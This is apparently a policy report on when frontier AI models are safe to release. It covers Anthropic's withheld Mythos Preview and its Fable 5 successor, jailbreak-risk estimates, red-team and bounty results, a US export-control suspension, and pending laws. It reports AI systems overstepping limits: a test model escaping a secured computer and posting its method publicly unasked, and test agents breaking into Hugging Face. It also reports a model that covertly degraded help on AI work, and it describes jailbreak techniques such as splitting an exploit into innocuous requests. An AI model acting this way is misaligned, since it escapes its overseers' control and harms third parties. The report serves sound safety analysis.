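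As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 100 people a year start planning a certain attack. Preparing it takes 10 weeks with an unprotected model, and 40 of them would persist that long. Safeguards increase the time to 30 weeks, and only 4 would persist. If 5% of those who persist succeed, there are 2 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.2 with them. If 0.1 attacks a year would have succeeded without the model, releasing it with safeguards adds 0.1. At $1 billion of damage per attack, the expected added damage is $100 million a year.

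If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, attackers no longer need the extra 20 weeks, but the rest of their work still takes time. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the expected harm passed the limit three months after such a breach. A developer that detects the problem and either repairs it or restricts access within a month would therefore stay under the limit. A month would be too slow if the attack took only a few days.

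That makes the method a poor fit for some kinds of hacking, where there are many routes to harm and a few good answers may be enough. Yet hacking was the main reason Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. The example also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it doesn't address concerns about states or criminal gangs. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, many of which come from surveys of experts. Choosing pessimistic values helps, but a model that is too pessimistic will raise so many false alarms that people start to ignore them.

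Even a rough model lets critics dispute specific estimates, such as whether more than 4 in 100 attackers would persist for 30 weeks. This is more useful than arguing about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk.

### Grading jailbreaks

Developers also need to know how serious a particular jailbreak is. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed four criteria for judging this, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which scores each criterion separately.

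| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single software flaw | Works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find | Already public |

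The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, for example because no quick repair exists, but they can't lower it.

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on when someone measures it. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now score zero, because every security scanner can detect the flaw. The score reflects a jailbreak's marginal risk, so one company's poorly protected release would lower the severity scores for jailbreaks of everyone else's models.

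Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but want equivalents for other dangers, such as biological weapons. They also object that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models and have an incentive to understate the severity, and they propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. Anthropic proposed the scale mainly for deciding how to respond to new jailbreaks. A developer could also use it to set a release condition, such as promising not to release a model with any known, unrepaired jailbreak above CJS-2. Outsiders could check that promise if someone other than the developer graded the jailbreaks.

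### Why the tests don't carry over to open weights

Only one of the five safeguard layers, trained refusals, still applies once people can download a model, so red-teaming the hosted version provides little evidence about the risk of publishing the weights.

Refusals alone are often weak even before anyone tampers with them. Oathout and colleagues, who work at the AI testing company Scale AI, tested models with 1,849 prompts about misusing hacking skills. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer to 44% of the prompts, while every leading closed model did so for less than 16%. The test used the open model as published, so the result probably understates what someone could get from it after further training.

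In Clymer and colleagues' formula, the evasion time *E*(*r*) normally grows as the attacker makes more requests. With open weights, it becomes the time needed to remove the safeguards once, which can be very short. Whoever removes them can then publish the altered model, and everyone else only has to download it. Fast detection no longer helps either, because the developer can't withdraw the copies.

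In a relevant test, skilled testers would get the weights and a realistic budget, retrain the model, and measure how much dangerous ability they recovered. Safeguards that keep the ability out of the model in the first place are the most likely to survive. Clymer and colleagues noted in 2025 that methods for erasing knowledge after training were fragile, and that it was unclear how well filtering the training data worked, since dangerous knowledge often has good uses too. Casper and colleagues were more positive about filtering in their 2026 review. But a user may be able to supply some of the missing knowledge in a prompt.

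A developer that wants to publish the weights of a dangerous model has to show that people can't restore the dangerous ability at a realistic cost, or that society can withstand the harm if they do. It can't rely on a safety case built around hosted safeguards.

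## Claude Mythos Preview, withheld in April 2026 and followed by a public version in June

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview inside the company on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems. Outsiders first heard of the model through a data leak in March, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). On 7 April Anthropic officially announced the model and said it would not be offered to the public.

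### The April decision

Anthropic withheld the model largely because of its hacking ability. The company said that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

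Mythos Preview was unusually good at turning flaws into working attacks, a step beyond finding them, which defenders also need to do. Anthropic later reported a test in which models tried to exploit known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's most capable public model before June. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, which they thought would take an expert more than ten hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-run company.

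Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, got access, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms restricted them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic used classifiers to monitor their use but not block it, so that they could use the model's full abilities for defence. On 2 June, Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

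Anthropic said in April that, before it could offer models of this class to everyone, it had to "make progress" on cybersecurity and other safeguards that would "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. Willison, who was not one of the trusted partners, wrote that he could accept the restricted release because the risks were credible and extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off".

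Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for hacking, so it did not require the company to withhold the model. The dangers the policy does cover gave Anthropic little reason to wait. In the system card, Anthropic judged that the risk of the model helping someone create new biological or chemical weapons would stay low even after a general release. Acting outside the policy let the company respond to the danger of hacking, but it also meant that when the wait would end depended on how Anthropic worded the announcement.

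That wording did better on the five-part test than OpenAI's for GPT-2, mainly because Anthropic named the kind of safeguard it needed.

| Part of the test | What Anthropic said in April |
|---|---|
| Capability | Finding and exploiting software flaws, plus unnamed "other" dangers |
| Safeguard | Systems that detect and block the most dangerous outputs |
| Test with a pass mark | None |
| Who decides | Not stated |
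| Review date and rule for rivals | Neither |

According to the system card, Anthropic planned to block "prohibited" requests and, "in many or most cases", high-risk ones in future public models with strong hacking skills. Fable 5's classifiers later aimed to block the same two categories. An outsider could check whether these blocks existed, but Anthropic's promise to make progress didn't specify how hard they should be to break. Anthropic also promised a public report within 90 days, but it was to cover lessons learned and flaws fixed, not the release condition. Although Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread before long, it did not say what it would do if a rival released them first.

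The April condition also didn't require any improvement in the model's own behaviour. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model yet, but thought it probably posed a greater risk of misaligned action than any model it had released before, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions it misbehaves. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In June, Anthropic rated the successor's alignment slightly below Mythos Preview's.

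### Two versions of one model

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, and the organisations using Mythos Preview could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards.

Anthropic kept its word and never made Mythos Preview generally available. But the model behind Fable 5 was at least as good at hacking. With its safeguards off, it exploited Firefox in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview, although the UK AI Security Institute found the two about equal on its own tests. The safety of the release therefore depended heavily on the classifiers. Someone who got past them would in effect have Mythos 5, at the same price that vetted organisations paid.

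Anthropic tested Fable 5 on ExploitBench, a set of tasks that involve attacking the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 of a possible 300 turns. When this happens in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 takes over. In the API, the request is refused unless the developer has opted in to that fallback. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 was no more useful for hacking than Opus 4.8, which anyone could already buy. That seems right for users who aren't trying to evade the safeguards, which nobody tried to do in these runs.

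These blocks were also Anthropic's choice. Besides its scaling policy, the company has a Frontier Compliance Framework, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union. This framework does have two levels for hacking, and Anthropic put the new model in the lower one, for models that still depend on people to carry out large operations. Anthropic said it chose to add blocks because the model did so well on its tests.

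The blocks on biology and chemistry went well beyond what Anthropic had suggested in April. The company had long blocked a narrow set of requests about biological weapons, but was no longer certain that this was enough. In one exercise, pairs of one biologist and one AI expert had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist did better than all three pairs with a specialist in plant disease. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic decided that the model fell short of its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

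Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could separate dangerous biology requests from the rest, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions affected "sometimes comically" broad. A small number of researchers were to get a version without the biology and chemistry blocks but with the hacking blocks still in place.

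Two more classifiers protect against copying and competition. One detects distillation, and the other detects work on building advanced AI models. The second caused the biggest argument of the launch. At first, Fable 5 gave worse help with such work without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball calling this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic changed this behavior within 48 hours, so that users now see when Opus 4.8 takes over.

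Anthropic's stated reason was that it might otherwise speed up developers with weaker safeguards than its own. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to block this work but allowed that those reasons could be partly competitive. The classifier has little to do with the dangers Anthropic cited for withholding Mythos Preview. It shows that a company can add restrictions that suit its business alongside ones that protect the public.

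### What the launch tests showed

Anthropic reported in its announcement that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The system card, published the same day, contains important qualifications to this result and several others.

| Who attacked | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, run by the testing company Gray Swan with Anthropic | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, two narrow ones |
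| Private bounty, run by the same two | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single questions, which sometimes worked for several steps of an attack |
| Trajectory Labs, a contractor | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another | One Firefox exploit, no universal jailbreak |
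| 10a Labs, a contractor | The classifiers, on a ransomware task | About 20 hours | No success |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of short hacking tasks |

Anthropic estimated the 1,000 hours from the number of attempts in the public bounty, where people attacked Opus 4.8, not Fable 5, behind almost the same classifiers. If the 2,000 submissions in the private bounty took as long as the public ones, they amount to about 20 hours of work on Fable 5. By the calculation used earlier for red-teaming, finding nothing in 20 hours only shows with 95% confidence that universal jailbreaks turn up less often than about once every seven hours, compared with once every 330 hours for the full 1,000. How far the larger figure applies to Fable 5 depends on how similar its safeguards were to those on Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was in a good position to judge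 but outsiders were not.

The bounty also made attackers' work harder than it would be in real life. They couldn't use the API to automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the classifier blocked them. Anthropic's automated attacker could go back, which makes its results more informative than the bounty's in this respect. It completed 57% of the tasks on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards and only 5% on Fable 5. Some of that improvement must come from blocking more, since Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than earlier models. The tasks were also short and simple, sometimes no more than encrypting files on a remote server.

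The most worrying result came from the UK AI Security Institute, whose experts had no stake in the launch. Within a few hours, they got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. Another partner, which Anthropic did not name, had found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single questions, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The two results are compatible because the institute developed its own jailbreak. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a whole one. They were still improving the method when Fable 5 went on sale. They warned that these were interim results from a compressed period of testing, and that the time they took should not be used to compare Fable 5 with other models.

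On launch day Anthropic published something close to a pass mark when it said it expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The institute's result and the five days Trajectory Labs needed to adapt its Firefox attack are both roughly consistent with that. But "several" is vague, and Anthropic did not say what would count as a failure or why several days would be long enough. A criminal group might spend a month on a jailbreak that it could reuse. Anthropic says it would quickly repair its safeguards after a public breach, but this helps only if it finds out about the breach.

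The claim that under 5% of sessions triggered a fallback came from Anthropic's own early data, collected before most customers had access. The figure is useful for judging how much the safeguards inconvenience users, but not how well they prevent misuse, since a classifier that never blocked anything would trigger no fallbacks. It is also an average, and a biologist or a security tester would have seen far more fallbacks than a novelist.

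Anthropic also thought that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It did not believe that such states were prioritizing this, and it was still developing its protections when it released the model.

### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both versions three days after the launch. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic said it aimed to block only searches that would find software flaws other widely available models could not. This limit therefore changes as those models improve.

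Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, went further and let everyone search source code for flaws. Anthropic still blocked searches of compiled programs, the form in which most commercial software reaches customers, because attackers are more likely than defenders to have only that form. The new classifiers also blocked far less of the ordinary work of defenders, such as fixing known flaws, but still more than the classifiers on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

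Anthropic relaxed these restrictions while the underlying model was getting more dangerous. With safeguards off, version 5.1 exploited Firefox in 98% of attempts. The remaining safeguards seem to have worked about as well as before. Anthropic's automated attacker had a similar success rate against both versions, and Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak in about 74 hours. In four sessions, though, its testers got a working exploit. They asked Fable 5.1 for pieces that looked harmless, such as a fix for a flaw and a test that the fix worked, and had a weaker model turn them into an exploit. A better classifier would not easily stop this, since Anthropic's policy allows each of the requests.

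The biology safeguards changed less. Version 5.1 again fell short of the threshold for new weapons, and Anthropic again kept the broad blocks as a precaution. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* argued that the possibility of catastrophic misuse justified the burden on honest researchers. By then, Anthropic had made Opus 5 the fallback for biology, so blocked researchers at least got help from a newer model. Researchers could also apply for access through a new Life Sciences Verification Program.

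Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs, began running on Mythos 5.1, giving enterprise customers another way to use the restricted version. Like OpenAI's preset voices, the product gives many people the benefit of a withheld capability without letting them direct it freely.

The current version, 5.2, keeps the split, but the safeguards hardly affect some kinds of scientific work. On one benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. For protein design, however, it published a score only for Mythos 5.2.

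Anthropic has also loosened its rule on data retention. It still stores traffic on Mythos models for 30 days by default, but it is preparing a system that runs its safety monitoring on data the customer holds. Until that system is ready, some vetted security customers with existing zero-data-retention agreements can keep them.

### Did Anthropic meet its condition?

Anthropic seems to have met its April condition as worded, which was to make progress on safeguards that detect and block dangerous outputs. Two months later, it had classifiers that were much harder to get around than any it had used against hacking before. It had also followed its plan to try such safeguards on Opus models first. Nolan quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, who said the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

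In the June announcement, Anthropic described the April condition as safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". That is a stricter standard than making progress. The evidence that Fable 5 met it is weaker than the evidence of progress, given what the UK AI Security Institute had managed in a few days.

The best evidence that something other than safety set the date is a post Anthropic published a week earlier. On 2 June it wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop". It called making them both strong and precise enough a major challenge. On 9 June it said its safeguards were robust enough. The bounty had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, so the classifiers can't have been entirely new. Anthropic may have been waiting for final results, or the 2 June post may have lagged behind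 its launch plans. Either way, anyone who took the post literally would have expected a much longer wait.

Nolan pointed out that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch. A new model that beat its competitors would help the listing, but nobody has shown that the filing affected the launch date. The timing alone is weak evidence, because Anthropic had already released two Opus models since April. *Behold Mythos!* mentions a more cynical view, that the warnings about Mythos were partly a way to persuade customers that Anthropic had the most powerful technology. The warnings may have had that effect, but outside testers confirmed that the model's hacking skills were real.

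Anthropic said its priority was to release Fable 5 safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Both sides can cite this. Broad blocks annoy paying customers, which a company that cared only about revenue would try to avoid. But they also let Anthropic launch with fairly strong safeguards before it had solved the harder half of the problem it described on 2 June, which was making them precise. Anthropic did not let ordinary users search their own code for flaws more freely until September.

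The most plausible account is that Anthropic built real safeguards and launched as soon as it thought it could defend them, accepting many false alarms to save time. Whether it launched too soon depends on how long the safeguards should have withstood attack, which the company had not specified in April. If it had said then that they must withstand two weeks of testing by the UK AI Security Institute, it could not have launched on 9 June, because the institute had not yet had two weeks to test them.

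## When governments set the condition for release

Three days after Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale, the US government in effect overruled the company's judgement that its safeguards were strong enough. The model was unavailable until 1 July. The government lifted its order without publishing the standard Fable 5 had to meet.

### From the Amazon report to the return

Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to produce findings about software vulnerabilities, including one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive took concerns about the safeguards to the White House. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, would neither confirm nor deny this, according to S&P Global (2026). "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the government's decision.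 Officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in the United States or abroad. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models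 for everyone.

The order therefore also cut off the vetted organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in important software, even though the Amazon report was about bypassing safeguards on the public version.

Lutnick used export law, which is mainly about who might receive a product. His two legal grounds were an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, and a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why lawyers were surprised. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had told companies that letting someone use software remotely, without handing over the code, was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over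 remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to Bove, these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The less restricted model thus came back before the one with strong safeguards. That makes sense under export law, because the government knew who would use Mythos 5, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

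### Two judgements of one bypass

The government acted on a single bypass. Anthropic argued that a bypass matters only if it gives attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. By the evening of the order, it had confirmed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what the report showed. It later found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. All eight weaker models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

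Kimi K2.7 is the most important comparison, because no US order can withdraw a model that people around the world have already downloaded. Any danger in the Amazon researchers' results therefore remained while Fable 5 was off the market. Anthropic says the bypass added nothing to existing tools. If that is right, the bypass would get the lowest grade on the company's later jailbreak severity scale.

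Anthropic's comparison is good evidence of what the Amazon researchers got out of Fable 5, but weaker evidence of what someone else could have got with the same technique. Anthropic described the flaws in the demonstration it saw as minor and already known, so it isn't surprising that weaker models could find them. A better test would use the technique to look for flaws that only the strongest models can find. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but didn't describe such a test. The government may have run one but hasn't published any results.

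The government's initial caution can reasonably be defended. In April Anthropic itself had thought this level of hacking skill too dangerous for general release, and only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from using it. If officials learned that someone had got past those safeguards and didn't yet know how far, a pause of a few days would be easy to justify. The 18 days of controls are harder to justify, because publicly available models could produce the same results.

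A rule that any bypass is enough to withdraw a model would also be very hard for any developer to meet. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that applying this standard to all developers would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government let Fable 5 return while Anthropic still expected people to find more jailbreaks, so it can't have been demanding perfect safeguards in the end.

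### What the new classifier fixed

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts succeeded independently, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after 69 attempts and a 95% chance after about 300. These figures probably overstate the danger, because a classifier that blocks one request is likely to block similar ones, repeated attempts can lead to a ban, and Anthropic said the answers that got through might not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

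A more serious limitation is that the figure covers only one technique. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the model can still find the same vulnerabilities, and that a filter tuned to a known technique does nothing against undiscovered techniques.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary of their view is accurate, the old safeguards were already strong, so weak safeguards can't have been the reason for the suspension unless the government required something even better and didn't say what.

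Some security experts thought the problem had no good solution. Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the Amazon report after Anthropic asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. Defenders need to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, and attackers can use much of the same information. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

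Anthropic showed that it could block the technique, but Moussouris was right that blocking it causes more false alarms. Anthropic didn't publish how many more harmless requests the new classifier flagged, so outsiders can't judge whether blocking the technique was worth the extra false alarms. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argued that the burden falls on organisations that will never qualify for Mythos 5. She also expected other American developers to make their filters oversensitive to avoid similar treatment.

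The restriction lasted only until 1 September, when Fable 5.1 made source-code searches available to everyone. Producing findings broadly like those that had led to the June suspension then became an ordinary feature.

### The unpublished standard

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria the department would use to lift the order, how long that would take and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard. They wanted answers by 26 June.

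Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic came that day. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter said the department had evaluated the "diversion risks", meaning the risks that the models would reach the wrong people, and that Lutnick had found the safeguards appropriate. This conclusion was not based on a published test.

The 30 June letter also set no pass mark. It listed three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. The government could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if "circumstances change". Spencer Fane notes that the detailed terms are secret, and that the letter doesn't define when controls would return and gives Anthropic no right to a hearing or appeal.

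The government set no publicly known standard for lifting the order beyond its own judgement that the risk had become acceptable. Anthropic reported the 99% figure as a result, and nobody has shown that the government required it. By the five-part test, the June order was even harder to check than Anthropic's April announcement, which had at least named the kind of safeguard the company needed to build. The order made clear which official was responsible, but it had no review date, and models that could produce the same findings stayed on sale.

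Kessler told the House hearing that the government independently assesses advanced models and that this kind of letter doesn't need formal approval from other departments. But the government hasn't published its assessment, so it is hard to rule out other motives. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about whether its concerns were objective.

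OpenAI's experience suggests that hostility wasn't the whole explanation. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't "optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Anthropic, but argues that secrecy makes abuse too easy. A president could, for example, delay one company's model while approving a competitor's.

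Anthropic said government officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts.

### What the law requires before release

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that created a voluntary process for early government access to AI models. Under the order, officials must develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners".

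The government's 30-day period comes before partners get access to a model, although news reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release. If the process had existed for Mythos Preview, the period would have ended when the Glasswing partners got access in April, two months before the public got Fable 5.

The order lets the government test a model early, but it doesn't specify how good the safeguards must be or what happens if the government is dissatisfied. It also includes an assurance that nothing in the section on releases authorises compulsory licensing. Kessler undermined this in July when he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the process. The administration reportedly finished the details in early August but kept them private. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports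 that they were still unpublished in October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models the process covered.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is compulsory but mostly concerns disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new advanced model by the time it releases the model. The framework must explain how the company reviews, before release, whether its safeguards are adequate. The law lets the company define "adequate", but the company can face a fine if it breaks its own rules.

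The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable risk" is a vague standard, but courts could have interpreted it, as they do in other areas of law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

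The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large-scale harm to public safety. Developers can choose to show compliance by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must set criteria for acceptable risk, and may release a model only if it meets them. Before release, they must normally send a report on the model to the European Commission's AI Office. They must also use independent evaluators unless an exception applies. A company still writes its own criteria, but it has to justify them to a regulator. The Act also lets the Commission require a developer to restrict or recall a model.

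| Rule | Duty before release | Who defines adequate safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | None, but early government access is available | No standard in the order |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | The company |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | The company |
| EU code of practice | Show that the remaining risk meets set criteria, and report to the AI Office | The company, subject to challenge by the Commission |

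None of these rules requires a minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks, so a model like Fable 5 could comply with all four and still have the weakness that led to the June order. That may have been sensible when lawmakers knew little about what good safeguards would look like. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supported transparency laws in California and New York for this reason. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to justify binding rules modelled on aviation safety. Under his proposal, independent experts would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a release over any of them, with protections against political favouritism.

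### The bills before Congress

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating advanced AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the proposals differ mainly in how much the government would require before it had to step in.

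The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it in July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes independent audits, incident reports and risk management plans, with duties that vary by the developer's size. The July version was meant to replace differing state rules with national standards, but Trahan's later revision would leave stronger state laws in place. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would still largely decide what counts as adequate unless the regulator blocked a model.

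Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as effectively a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Under FRONTIER, by contrast, a model can go on sale unless the regulator acts. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore let more dangerous models through under FRONTIER and delay more safe ones under MONITOR.

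The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would have the government monitor models during development as well. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials wouldn't have to learn about a model's weaknesses from a rival's researchers. Developers would be liable if their models harmed third parties through actions nobody intended, which would give them a reason to keep improving safeguards after passing a test. The government could also require limits on how quickly capabilities grow. However, most of these measures would take 18 months to start, and Anthropic went from announcing Mythos Preview to selling Fable 5.1 in less than five months.

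In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies", compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The revised FRONTIER Act gives states that freedom but does not provide for binding standards set by the government. MONITOR comes closer to such standards, because the regulator would have the final say on each release. But an approval requirement would make the release condition checkable only if the regulator also published its tests and pass marks. Otherwise a developer could have a legal right to a decision but little idea of what it had to prove, much like Anthropic in June.

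## The OpenAI and Anthropic release delays of August to November 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing company. OpenAI had given them exercises from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, but nobody had asked them to attack another business. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) lists the break-in among several serious incidents involving unreleased models.

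Keeping a model off the market can't prevent an accident like this. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, it was mainly worried about what malicious users would do with it. By August 2026 developers also had to consider whether a model would stay within its instructions when its users were honest. Some of the usual safeguards, such as vetting customers and banning accounts, hardly help when the customer has done nothing wrong. The developer has to train the model to respect limits, restrict which systems it can reach, and watch its actions closely enough to stop it in time.

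The calculation also differs from the earlier one for misuse because it starts from all ordinary use rather than the number of would-be attackers, which may be small. Suppose agents carry out *n* tasks a day, take a seriously harmful step that nobody authorised in a share *m* of them, and a monitor stops a share *c* of those steps. The expected number of harmful incidents a day is *n* × *m* × (1 − *c*). Even a very low rate matters, since with 10 million tasks a day, a rate of one in a million and a monitor that stops 90% of harmful steps, one incident a day is expected. A company's own staff set far fewer tasks than its customers do, but their agents may be able to reach the company's code and computing clusters, so each incident could be worse.

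Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If so, its customers' agents had stronger safeguards than the ones in its own test environment.

### GPT-6 Astra

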